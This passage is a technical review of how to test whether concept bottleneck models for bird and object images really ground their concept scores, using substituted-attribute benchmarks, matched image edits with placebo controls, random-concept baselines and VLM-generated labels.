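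Ngo and colleagues tested the explanation without a yes-or-no cut-off by checking how often a model scored the new attribute above the one typical of the species. Their joint reader predicts all attributes from the whole bird, while each of their isolated readers receives only one region, such as the head or wing. They also tested APN-lite, a simplified version of a network that finds each attribute by comparing the image with a learned prototype.

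| Model | New attribute scored higher, SUB | Same attribute scored higher, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reader | 44.4% | – |
| Isolated readers | 55.9% | 13.9% |
| APN-lite | 60.1% | 31.6% |

The joint reader ranked the new attribute first in fewer than half of the images, so cut-offs alone cannot explain poor results on SUB. The isolated readers did better, though they still failed on 44.1% of the images. Their improvement suggests that information from the rest of the bird contributed to the joint reader's errors. A head reader receives the crown, bill and eyes together, so it can infer one from the others. Ten of SUB's 32 attributes concern these parts or the forehead.

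The real photographs provide a baseline because the typical attribute should usually rank first in them. APN-lite had the highest score on SUB, but it also ranked the "new" attribute first in 31.6% of real photographs, only 28.5 points below its SUB score. The isolated readers' scores differed by 42.0 points between the two sets, so by this measure they responded more to the substitution than APN-lite did, despite scoring lower on SUB.

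The results are good evidence that many concept scores depend heavily on something other than the named feature, but weaker evidence that the scores depend on the species' identity.

### Separating the other explanations

Low scores on SUB have several possible causes, which call for different controls. The table uses crowns as the example.

| Possible cause | Control | Result expected from this cause |
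|---|---|---|
| Generated images in general | Generated Blue Jays with their usual blue crowns | The model often misses "blue crown" as well |
| Unfamiliar combination | Generated birds of a species that naturally has a grey crown | The model detects grey crowns there but not on Blue Jays |
| Decision threshold | Grey-crowned and white-crowned versions of the same species | "Grey crown" scores are higher for the grey-crowned birds, even if below 0.5 |
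| Rare or difficult attribute | Real photographs in which people have confirmed a grey crown | The model often misses grey crowns there too |
| Old colour elsewhere on the bird | Species with the old colour only on the crown | The model stops reporting the old crown colour |

Bader and colleagues report no scores for generated birds with their usual attributes in the paper or its appendix. They had generated 20 ordinary images of each species while choosing which species to include, so a rough version of this control would have taken little extra work. The human results don't replace it, because people can recognise a crown even when they barely notice how the image differs from a CBM's training photographs.

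Without this control, an S+ of 40.8 could reflect lower accuracy on all generated birds. If the model detected the usual attributes of generated birds only 45% of the time, most of the difference from CUB would come from the images themselves. If it detected them 95% of the time, the generator would be an unlikely cause and the substitution a more likely one.

SUB is partly meant to test models on unfamiliar combinations of attributes, but a detector can fail on these for more than one reason. Because grey crowns and grey backs usually occur together in training, one detector may have learned to predict "grey crown" only when the bird has both. Another may use the back alone. Both would miss the grey crown on a Blue Jay, so a low S+ doesn't distinguish partial grounding from none. Generated birds with a grey back and a crown of another colour would separate the two detectors, since only the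 second would predict a grey crown.

SUB already contains images for the threshold control. Its attributes include grey, white, black and pink crowns, though not every species has all four. For each species with at least two crown colours that the model can score, an evaluator can calculate how often the score for one colour, such as grey, is higher on a random image with that crown colour than on a random image with another. This within-species AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and all the images come from the same generator. A detector that gives every recognisable Blue Jay the same grey-crown score would get 50%, while a grounded one should get close to 100%. A detector could also do well by recognising that the altered bird resembles another species, so the evaluator still needs to check the scores for unrelated parts.

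Results should be reported separately for each attribute because some attributes are rare. The concepts usually used from CUB can belong to as few as 10 of the 200 species, and a detector may have learned to predict the rarest ones only when the evidence is very strong. Comparing each attribute's S+ with its detection rate on real photographs that clearly show it would reveal whether the attribute is hard for the model to detect even without substitution. Overall CUB accuracy can't provide this baseline, because most of the labels used to compute it are "absent". People also need to check the photographs, since CUB's labels are often inconsistent about what is visible.

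These controls compare groups of different images, so some of the variation between groups comes from pose, lighting and background. Comparing two edits of the same photograph removes most of that variation.

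## Editing photographs in matched pairs

An image-editing model can turn the crown of a photographed Blue Jay grey and leave the rest of the picture almost unchanged. An evaluator then runs the CBM on both versions and compares the concept scores. If the scores depend on the crown, the score for "blue crown" should fall and the score for "grey crown" should rise. Side effects of the editing can also change the scores, and most of the work in a paired test goes into measuring and limiting them.

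### What pairing adds

Pairing makes the estimated change in a concept score more precise. Let σ be the standard deviation of a concept's score across photographs, assumed to be the same before and after editing, and let ρ be the correlation between a photograph's two scores. The variance of the estimated change is

2σ²/n with n edited images and n unrelated unedited ones

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n with n matched pairs

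At ρ = 0.9, 100 pairs are as precise as 1,000 unpaired images of each kind.

Matched pairs also supply a baseline, which SUB lacks because it has no images from before the substitution. On SUB, the independent CBM with class-level hard labels predicted the new attribute 7.6 points less often than the old one. If that gap had been 75 points on the same birds before the substitution, it would have shrunk by about 67 points, a strong response. If it had been only 10 points, it would have shrunk by about 2, and the model would hardly have responded. SUB's scores would be the same in both cases.

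Pairing doesn't remove the difference between photographs and generated pictures, and it can introduce one, because the "before" image comes from a camera and the "after" image from a model. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited images to contradict VLMs' priors, for example by turning an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. To address this difference, they also generated or regenerated the ordinary images with the same model, so that both kinds would carry its traces.

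### Two sets of edited pairs

Klotz and colleagues built two collections of matched pairs, synCUB for bird attributes and synCOCO for objects in everyday scenes. For synCUB, they started from SUB's 33 species and its longer list of 45 attributes. To give a bird a spotted breast, they gave FLUX.2, a newer model from the developer of FLUX.1-dev, a photograph of the bird to edit and a reference photograph of another bird with a spotted breast. They prompted the model to change only that attribute and to preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. The reference serves the same purpose as the guide picture in Tied Diffusion Guidance, but it is a real photograph.

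The reference birds came from species in which the attribute is common and annotators were confident about it. Each edit changes two labels, because a breast that becomes spotted also stops being solid. The final set has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes.

For synCOCO, Klotz and colleagues only removed objects, since replacing a table with a car, for example, would produce an implausible scene. In each photograph they chose the kind of object with the fewest instances, or the largest of these if there was a tie, and asked FLUX.2 to remove every instance. This gave 2,534 usable pairs covering 79 of COCO's 80 object categories. The missing category is the computer mouse, because the reviewers rejected every attempt to remove one.

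### How sparse autoencoders responded

Klotz and colleagues used the pairs to test sparse autoencoders, which are not standard CBMs. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's internal representation from a set of units, only a few of which are active for any image. Nobody names the units in advance, so the researchers matched them to attributes afterwards. In their main method, they selected for each attribute up to three units whose on-off pattern across ordinary photographs agreed well with the labels, and counted the attribute as detected if any of these units was active.

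Their measure, the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore), compares detection rates before and after the edit:

Δ_add = rate for the new attribute after the edit − its rate before

Δ_rem = rate for the old attribute after the edit − its rate before

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

A perfect detector scores 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where the edits add nothing. A detector that ignores the edit scores 0. Untrained autoencoders scored close to 0 on both sets, and trained ones scored clearly higher.

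Agreement with the labels did not reliably predict how the autoencoders responded to edits. In one type trained on CLIP's representations of birds, agreement kept improving as the number of units grew to 2,048, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across the autoencoders tested on synCOCO, the correlation between agreement and TAPAScore was near zero with the main matching method and negative when each object matched a single unit. An autoencoder can therefore agree better with the labels while responding less to the objects. For example, the four images that most strongly activated a unit matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball.

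Klotz and colleagues also checked attributes that an edit should not have affected. On average, 21% of these switched between detected and undetected on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO, which the researchers consider low. Random switches in both directions cancel out in an average, so they would not produce a high TAPAScore. But because about one in five untouched attributes switched on synCUB, a change in a single pair is weak evidence that the model responded to the edit. A consistent drift in one direction would bias the score, and averaging the signed changes of untouched attributes would reveal it.

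A CBM test could reuse the image pairs, the before-and-after comparison and the check on untouched attributes. It would not need the matching step, because each concept score already has a name. It could also compare scores instead of yes-or-no detections. The evaluator would have to leave out pairs made from the CBM's training photographs.

### A procedure for concept bottleneck models

1. Choose the concept and a rival cue. For "blue crown", the rival might be the barred wings. A good way to find rivals is to look at images that score highly without showing the concept. When Klotz and colleagues did this for "orange upperparts", three of the four top birds were orange underneath.
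2. Write an edit for each. The target edit turns the crown grey and leaves the wings alone, while the rival edit makes the wings plain and leaves the crown blue. Together with the original and a version with both changes, they give all four combinations of crown and wings.
3. Verify the target and the other attributes. People should confirm that the crown is grey and that the forehead, back and wings have not changed. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label each main test image without knowing the intended answer, and kept it only if both chose that answer.
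4. Add control edits with the same editor. One control redraws the crown in its original blue. Another recolours a patch of background of the same size.
5. Score the change. Let z be the concept's logit, which is more sensitive than the probability when the model is confident. For each photograph,

   adjusted change = (z_target − z_original) − (z_control − z_original) = z_target − z_control

6. Report uncertainty by photograph. Ten edits of one photograph are not ten independent observations. The evaluator can resample whole photographs, keeping all the edits of each one together, and recompute the average each time.

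The original score cancels out in step 5, so the adjusted change compares two images that have both been through the editor. The original score is still useful for checking that the model detected the concept before any editing.

Edits that suggest a different concept while leaving the object recognisable can reveal a model's reliance on context. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 2,146 test images in which an object keeps its outline but its surface, surroundings or material changes. They tested models that outline whatever a text prompt names. One of these models, SAM3, confidently outlined a teddy bear in a snowy scene when prompted with "polar bear".

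### A worked example

The table shows invented "blue crown" logits for six photographs of Blue Jays. The control edit redraws the crown in the same blue.

| Photograph | Original | Crown turned grey | Crown redrawn in blue | Raw change | Control change | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −2.2 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
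| 4 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| Average | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | −2.00 | −1.65 | −0.35 |

Editing the crown from blue to grey lowered the average logit from 2.2 (a probability of 90%) to 0.2 (55%). Redrawing the crown in its original blue also lowered it, to 0.55 (63%), so less than a fifth of the raw change came from turning the crown grey. The raw change alone would therefore overstate how much the score depends on the crown's colour.

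The 95% confidence interval is −2.5 to −1.5 for the raw change and −0.72 to +0.02 for the adjusted change. Because the adjusted interval includes zero, these six photographs don't establish that the colour matters. With the same spread between photographs, estimating the adjusted change to within 0.1 would take about 50 photographs.

The rival edit can show what the score depends on instead. Suppose making the wings plain lowers the same score by 3.1, and redrawing them with their bars lowers it by 1.2. The adjusted change is −1.9, more than five times the crown's.

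A faulty control can hide a real effect. If the editor redraws the crown in a paler blue, some of the score change in the control reflects lost evidence, and subtracting it makes the model look less grounded than it is. Control images therefore need the same checks as target images. If recolouring the background as a control barely changes the score, the large effect of redrawing the crown comes from something about that area, such as lost feather texture, rather than from a general sensitivity to edited images.

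### How edits go wrong

Mohammad and Younis (*Shift-Reliance Alignment*, 2026) measured how much editing affects VLMs that answer yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. They erased the object and filled the gap with an inpainting model, which generates plausible background. Their placebo edits did the same to an object-sized area of background with no labelled object.

In two small VLMs, with 99 test items, erasing the object moved the log-odds of "yes" by 2.8 to 3.8. The placebo edits moved them by 0.32 to 0.41, about a tenth as much. Erasing the object moved the log-odds for an unrelated question, whether the scene was indoors, by 0.17 to 0.26. These figures are root mean squares, which ignore the direction of each change, so an evaluator can't subtract one from another. They still show that editing itself explains little of the response to erasing an object.

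The same may not hold for bird attributes. Turning a crown grey is a much smaller change than erasing a whole object, and a disturbance of 0.4 would equal a fifth of the raw change in the worked example. Blurring an unrelated part of a bird also had a substantial effect in Saralajew and colleagues' audit. Researchers therefore have to measure the placebo effect again for each model, editor and type of concept.

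A placebo edit cannot reveal an incomplete removal. Mohammad and Younis define a VLM's reliance on the surrounding scene as its probability of answering wrongly about the erased object, minus that probability for an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. A shadow or other trace of the erased object can lead the VLM to answer "yes", which counts as reliance on the scene. In their check of 100 edited images, an object detector still found the erased object in 20. Dropping those 20 images lowered average reliance across 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228.

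Traces of the removed feature have the opposite effect on a test of grounding. If a little blue remains on the crown, a well-grounded "blue crown" score may stay high, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the score depends on something else.

When Mohammad and Younis dropped the faulty images, their ranking of the 30 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.97). For 18 of the models, their measure also predicted how often each reported absent objects in unedited photographs (rank correlation 0.78, or 0.89 without the faulty images). This is good evidence that responses to edits can predict behaviour on ordinary photographs, at least for VLMs and whole objects.

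*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with removing objects to check descriptions of individual units in an image network. Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the matching unit's activation almost to zero. In other cases, the image editor left the object in place or changed unrelated features. It also sometimes returned an image with a different resolution, which can lower activations by itself and make a failed edit look successful. Resizing both images in the same way reduces this risk, and control edits with the same editor help measure any remaining effect.

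The table shows how often checks found faulty edits. In the two collections by Klotz and colleagues, an image network trained on the original CUB or COCO labels first flagged every pair in which it misclassified the edited attribute or object before or after the edit.

| Edits | Check | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| synCUB, not flagged | People, blind sample of 150 | 10.7% |
| synCUB, flagged | People, blind sample of 150 | 20.7% |
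| synCOCO, not flagged | People, all 2,504 pairs | 36.1% |
| synCOCO, flagged | People, 1,488 pairs | 37.3% |
| Objects erased by Mohammad and Younis | Object detector, 100 images | 20% |

On synCOCO, pairs that passed the automatic check were faulty almost as often as flagged ones, mostly because part of the object remained. The comparison isn't exact, because the reviewers prioritized rare objects among the flagged pairs. In a blind sample, 32.7% of the passed pairs and 41.3% of the flagged pairs were faulty, a difference that could be due to chance. People approved every pair in the final synCOCO set, so these faults mainly made more work for the researchers.

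People reviewed only the flagged pairs in synCUB, so some faulty edits remain. The first review removed 130 of roughly 1,650 flagged pairs, or 8%, compared with 20.7% in the later blind check. By the blind check's standard, about 12% of the final pairs would be faulty. The review categories also suggest that the researchers kept some pairs in which the editor had changed more than the intended attribute. Anyone using synCUB to test a CBM should recheck the pairs for the concepts they are testing.

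### Checking edits without biasing the test

Software can check whether an edit stayed in the right place. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) used such a check in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, where they edited the visual features that VLMs cited in explaining their answers. Their program outlines the target, aligns the original and edited images, and marks every pixel that changed noticeably. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. When an edit failed, the program tried once more, and about 20% of the failed edits passed on the second try.

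The program's verdicts on 128 edits matched one person's in 89.8% of cases and another's in 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other in 86.7%. But its limits are too loose for edits to parts of birds. If the crown fills 2% of a photograph and the whole bird fills 25%, an editor that repainted the entire bird would change only 23.5% of the pixels outside the crown, and the edit would pass. The program also checks only where pixels changed, so a crown that turned green instead of grey would pass too.

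A VLM can check the colour, but the check is circular if the same VLM supplied the concept labels for the CBM. Suppose an editor makes 100 images of Blue Jays with grey crowns, and 80 of the edits are good. The VLM reports a grey crown in 50 of the good images and 5 of the bad ones, so the evaluator keeps those 55. A CBM that has learned to copy the VLM also reports a grey crown in all 55 and appears perfect, even though it detects the new colour in only 50 of the 80 good images (62.5%).

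A checker trained on the same labels as the CBM causes the same problem. The network that Klotz and colleagues trained on CUB labels flagged 54% of the synCUB pairs, but people who reviewed the flagged pairs kept about 92% of them. Discarding every flagged pair would therefore have removed mostly good edits that the network had misread. CBMs trained on the same labels would probably have done better on the remaining pairs than on the full set.

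The evaluator can reduce this bias by using a checker with different training data and by having people judge a random sample of both accepted and rejected edits. Reporting the result before and after automatic filtering shows how much the filter changes it. When Ding and colleagues replaced the language model that chose the features and judged the answers, the average consistency score of one VLM fell from about 0.60 to 0.54. Replacing the image editor changed the score by only about 0.01.

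### Why photographs make better starting points

An evaluator could avoid photographs by generating images with and without a concept. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, compared generated and real examples of 41 concepts, such as "striped" and "metal". From each set of examples, they computed the concept's direction inside an image network, much as a post-hoc CBM does.

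The directions from generated and real examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator, where 1 means identical directions. The generated examples were also less varied. Their average CLIP similarity to one another was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the real ones.

Astolfi and colleagues then used an editing model to remove each concept from photographs of a related class, such as stripes from zebras, and measured how far the concept's estimated importance to the class fell. It fell by an average of 0.031 for directions based on real examples and 0.013 to 0.016 for those based on generated ones. The edited photographs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the examples. But the size of the drop varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.065 for the real examples.

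Editing a photograph keeps most of the variety of a real scene, but a generator still produces the edited part. If every grey crown has the same smooth, vivid grey, the test covers only that version of the concept. Using several reference photographs for each attribute would make the edits more varied.

### Concepts that resist separate editing

Some concepts cannot change while everything else stays the same. Astolfi and colleagues asked their image editor to remove the roundness from golf balls, which also makes them hard to recognize as golf balls. They found that the network's confidence in the class tended to fall most where the concept's importance fell most (a rank correlation of 0.66), and took this as a sign that the removals had worked. But an edit that damaged the whole object could also lower both confidence and importance.

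Size is difficult to edit in isolation because a photograph shows how large a bird is mainly through its surroundings, such as the leaves beside it. Enlarging the bird also enlarges its markings and covers more of the background, while shrinking the leaves changes only the background. A "large bird" score that changes when the leaves shrink may therefore reflect legitimate evidence of size, although the same response would be a fault in a "blue crown" score.

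Attributes can also overlap. The crown borders the forehead, and changing a bird's main colour also alters the labels for its back, wings and belly. If an editor can't separate two attributes, the evaluator can change them together and report the result for the pair. That result would show whether the scores respond to that area of the bird, but not whether the model can tell the two attributes apart. Rendered birds with interchangeable parts are better for testing that.

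When an edit changes a trait that helps to define a species, the correct class label may become unclear. If a Blue Jay's crown is edited to grey, the correct score for the crown concept is clear, but the bird may no longer look enough like a Blue Jay to be labelled as one. Liang and colleagues faced this problem when they turned an aeroplane into a cloud of the same shape, and they changed the correct label to "cloud".

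An unchanged class prediction can be reasonable. Ding and colleagues note that a car without headlights is still recognisable from its tyres and windscreen. Similarly, a Blue Jay edited to have a grey crown keeps its barred wings and black necklace, so a CBM that correctly lowers its "blue crown" score may still reasonably predict the same species.

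## Testing models whose concept labels come from elsewhere

Many recent CBMs classify images that nobody has labelled with concepts. Their builders instead use either a separate set of images that has concept labels or labels produced by a VLM. Both greatly reduce annotation work, but they leave the evaluator without correct concept labels to compare the concept scores with.

### Two substitutes for human labels

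The separate set is often Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with colours, textures, parts and objects. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how a post-hoc CBM uses such a set. For "striped", the builder runs pictures with and without stripes through the frozen network, finds the linear boundary between the two groups, and uses the direction perpendicular to that boundary to represent the concept.

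VLMs can supply labels in several ways. If CLIP is also the image network, the builder can use its text vector for "striped wing" as the concept's direction. A label-free CBM, which also works with other image networks, trains a linear layer to reproduce CLIP's ratings of how well each training image matches each concept's name. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, and counts a concept as present if the detector draws a box for it with high enough confidence.

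VLG-CBM prompts the detector only with concepts listed for the image's own class, so its concept labels carry information about the class, as do Shi and colleagues' training labels.

Language models often write the concept lists, so the lists are worth reading before any testing. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) reports finding "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse" on published lists for the bird dataset CUB. A photograph can't show a voice, so a score for "loud, rasping voice" must depend on something else.

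### A concept layer with random weights

Every model of this kind needs a control in which random numbers replace the concept directions. The evaluator keeps the same image network and the same number of concepts, leaves the random directions untrained, and trains only the label predictor. The resulting scores mean nothing, but they can support nearly the same class accuracy as named concepts:

1. The frozen network turns each image into d features. A ResNet-18, for example, produces 512.
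2. Each random score is a weighted sum of these features, so K scores give K different sums.
3. The features of real images usually vary in far fewer than d independent ways. With enough sums, it is possible to work out the original features.
4. The label predictor can learn weights that undo the mixing and apply the original classifier.

Suppose a network has two features, a₁ and a₂, and its classifier scores "Blue Jay" as a₁ + 2a₂. Two random concepts are c₁ = 2a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂. Then c₁ − c₂ equals a₁ + 2a₂, so a label predictor with weights of 1 and −1 reproduces the original score. If someone named the two concepts "blue crown" and "hooked bill", the explanation would be that the bird is a Blue Jay because it has a blue crown and no hooked bill.

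Schmalwasser and colleagues give the general construction. Assume that the features a lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace, so that a = Uz, where z has m numbers and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. The concept layer computes c = σ(Pa), where P holds K random directions and σ is an invertible function. If K is at least m, the matrix PU has an exact left inverse with probability 1, written (PU)†, and

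a = U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c)

The label predictor only needs to apply the original classifier to this reconstruction. When σ leaves the sums unchanged, as in a standard post-hoc CBM, a single linear layer can do both the reconstruction and the classification.

Srivastava and colleagues had already proved a bound that doesn't assume a subspace. For a class score with feature weights w, the expected squared error of the best approximation from k random concepts is at most

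λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that k need not approach d. If the features lie near a smooth curved surface of dimension m, the number of random directions that preserves distances between images grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. Recovering features from a curved surface may take a more flexible label predictor than the usual linear one, however.

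Srivastava and colleagues limited the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. Each cell in the table below gives the class accuracy they measured with a limit of five concepts, followed by the average accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30.

| Dataset | Image network | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 68% / 77% | 84% / 85% | 89% / 89% |
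| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 30% / 47% | 57% / 62% | 66% / 66% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18% / 40% | 53% / 62% | 60% / 63% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41% / 62% | 60% / 68% | 73% / 74% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25% / 40% | 31% / 53% | 60% / 66% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 69% / 73% | 54% / 69% | 76% / 76% |

Srivastava and colleagues recommend the limit of five because it usually lowers accuracy much more with random concepts than with named ones. The last row, for a ResNet-18 on CUB, is an exception. Random concepts beat the label-free CBM by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. Debole and colleagues note that this network had been pretrained on CUB. Its features probably separate the species so well that a few random mixtures of those features are enough to tell the species apart. The random control is therefore still needed when the number of concepts is limited.

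Schmalwasser and colleagues ran the control without such a limit on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements, a synthetic dataset described below. As they added random concepts, class accuracy approached that of the original network. A linear decoder also rebuilt the network's features from the random scores with decreasing error, as the explanation predicts. Models with named concepts did only slightly better than random layers of the same size.

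Another version of the control keeps the training method but replaces the concept names. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained CBMs on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet, with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts. The models reached more than 85% accuracy with either set. The researchers attribute this to the purely linear design. If a is the feature vector, W_c computes the concepts and W_f computes the classes, then the class scores are W_f W_c a, which is equivalent to one linear layer applied to the features. They propose adding a nonlinear step to the concept detector so that the two layers no longer reduce to one. But Koh and colleagues' original detectors were also nonlinear, and their jointly trained models still leaked.

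If a model classifies barely better with named concepts than with random ones, its class accuracy can't be evidence that its concept scores are accurate, though they still may be.

### Known concepts in the Elements dataset

Elements consists of drawings of simple objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small network on drawings with several objects, froze it, and built post-hoc CBMs to classify drawings with one object. A random guess would be right one time in 36.

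They tested each concept layer with two label predictors. One was trained on the layer's scores in the usual way. The other was a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right and cannot adapt to anything else in the scores.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
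| Drawings in which every object has the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Drawings in which at least one object has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of true labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

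The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, even where the concept scores were badly wrong. The layer trained on visually different images had 98% concept accuracy on those images but 77% on the task. The problem was far easier to see with the fixed rule than with the trained predictor.

Concept accuracy can also be misleading. The layer in the second row was only 70% accurate, but the fixed rule worked almost perfectly with its scores. Its directions nearly matched those learned from true labels, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, so its scores probably ranked the concepts correctly and only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was wrong. Accuracy was misleading in the opposite way for Grounding DINO, which rarely detected the concepts in these drawings. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a layer that predicts "absent" most of the time can be fairly accurate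 without identifying anything.

Comparing directions is less reliable across training methods. The layer trained on randomly flipped labels had a cosine similarity of 0.02 to the reference directions, even though its concept accuracy was 98%.

Wrong concepts and leakage were also separate problems. The layer with perfect concepts scored 0.56 on one leakage measure when paired with its trained predictor, which was higher than the three layers trained on other images scored (0.41 to 0.49).

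### When the concept images differ from the task images

A direction learned from striped fabrics may not pick out striped wings. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this a covariate shift, meaning that the images differ but the definition of the concept stays the same. They bound the resulting error with a theorem from research on transferring models between datasets:

J_task ≤ J_concept + ½d + Ω + λ

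J_task is the concept layer's average absolute error on task images, and J_concept is its error on the concept images. The divergence d measures how different the two sets are. Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the lowest combined error a single concept layer can achieve on both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat Ω as constant when comparing sets of equal size and λ as negligible, which leaves d as the quantity to measure.

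To estimate d, the evaluator trains a classifier on the network's features to tell concept images from task images. If its error rate on new images is ε, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

d is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it is perfect (ε = 0). This estimate needs no concept labels for the task images.

Suppose a "striped" direction has an error of 0.05 on its concept images, and we ignore the last two terms. If the classifier confuses the two sets 40% of the time, d is 0.4 and the error on the task is at most 0.25. If it confuses them only 5% of the time, d is 1.8 and the bound is 0.95, which guarantees almost nothing because the error cannot exceed 1 for scores between 0 and 1. Bird photographs and a general collection such as Broden are probably easy to tell apart, so the estimate is more useful for choosing between concept sets than for guaranteeing that any one set gives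 a low error.

On Elements, the estimated divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy between datasets. For CUB and Broden, it was above 0.85 after matching concepts such as "bill" and "beak". This second result is weaker than it looks because there are only four ways to assign two datasets as source and target, and two of those use the same dataset twice. To imitate a task without concept labels, the researchers also trained each concept on source images that showed it and target images that lacked it. With Broden as the source and CUB as the target, a concept layer could separate the two groups by recognising the dataset, which would raise both the error and the divergence.

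The classifier can also raise a false alarm, because it may tell the sets apart by something unrelated to the concept, such as image sharpness. It can't detect a spurious cue that both sets share, since the divergence can then be zero.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Having a VLM label the task images themselves avoids this shift, but the labels contain mistakes. The harm from these mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern.

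In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 500 show sky, and 250 of those also show clouds. A VLM that labels a photograph "clouds" whenever it detects sky is wrong about 250 photographs. A concept layer trained on those labels learns to detect sky, so it also mislabels every clear sky. If the VLM instead made 250 mistakes at random, about 75% of the cloudy photographs and 25% of the others would carry the label "clouds". A layer that fits these labels would score cloudy photographs near 0.75 and the others near 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.5 would classify them all correctly.

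Schmalwasser and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let δₖ be the VLM's label for concept k minus the true label, and let fⱼ be the network's jth feature. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss, training on the VLM's labels gives the best layer for the true labels if

average of δₖ × fⱼ over the task images = 0, for every k and j

This holds if the labels are correct or if the errors are unrelated to the features. Random flips don't quite meet the second condition, although Schmalwasser and colleagues use them as their example of harmless noise. A flip always lowers the label of a cloudy photograph and raises the label of a clear one, so the errors are related to any feature that detects clouds. The flips pull all scores towards the middle, as in the example, which matters little for yes-or-no answers.

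Their metric has two parts: the average size of the label error, and the absolute correlation between the error and each feature,

ρₖⱼ = |corr(δₖ, fⱼ)|

A concept is at risk when both are large. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and significance tests confirmed that the errors were systematic. Errors were also systematic for all three on the first 50 CUB concepts, whereas randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced no such pattern. Some of the correlation on CUB may come from systematic errors in the human labels used as ground truth.

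The average correlation is a poor guide for choosing a VLM. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion, but the three averages hardly differ. The fixed rule reached only 4% with Grounding DINO's labels, compared with 54% with CLIP's and 78% with DINOv3's. The metric also requires true labels for a reasonable number of images, because with n images, unrelated errors produce an average absolute correlation of about 0.8/√n, which is 0.15 for 30 images.

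The sky example has a counterpart in birds. The VLMs tested on SUB tended to report a species' usual attribute even after it had been replaced, and a CBM trained on a VLM's labels could learn to do the same.

### Deleting the evidence from label-free models

Jeon and colleagues tested whether label-free models depend on the region a concept names. Each bird concept combined a part with an attribute, such as "black beak". They used GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, to label the concepts in each image, and human annotators marked the parts in a sample of images. The table gives the share of the concept score that remained after they masked the part that the concept names. During training, their own model, LCBM, uses CLIP's ratings of image patches to steer each concept towards matching regions.

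| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 87% | 90% | 79% |
| ImageNet animals | 94% | 99% | 88% |
| Skin disease photographs | 81% | 89% | 66% |

The reported ratios and differences imply that the label-free CBM's average score on CUB fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. The model would still have predicted most of the concepts after the evidence for them was removed, although the underlying logits may have changed more than the scores.

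The test has no control mask. But Raman and colleagues ran a controlled test, and a label-free CBM's scores on CUB changed by almost the same amount whichever part the mask covered. Together, the two results are fairly strong evidence that these scores depend little on the named part.

Jeon and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the concepts that contributed most to each prediction were visible in the image. On CUB, it confirmed 68% of them for VLG-CBM and 45% for the label-free CBM. But the attribution map covered the named part in 54% of cases for VLG-CBM and 65% for the label-free CBM. This suggests that VLG-CBM relied less on where the attributes were, as one would expect if its scores partly tracked the species.

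### Concept quality with labels from foundation models

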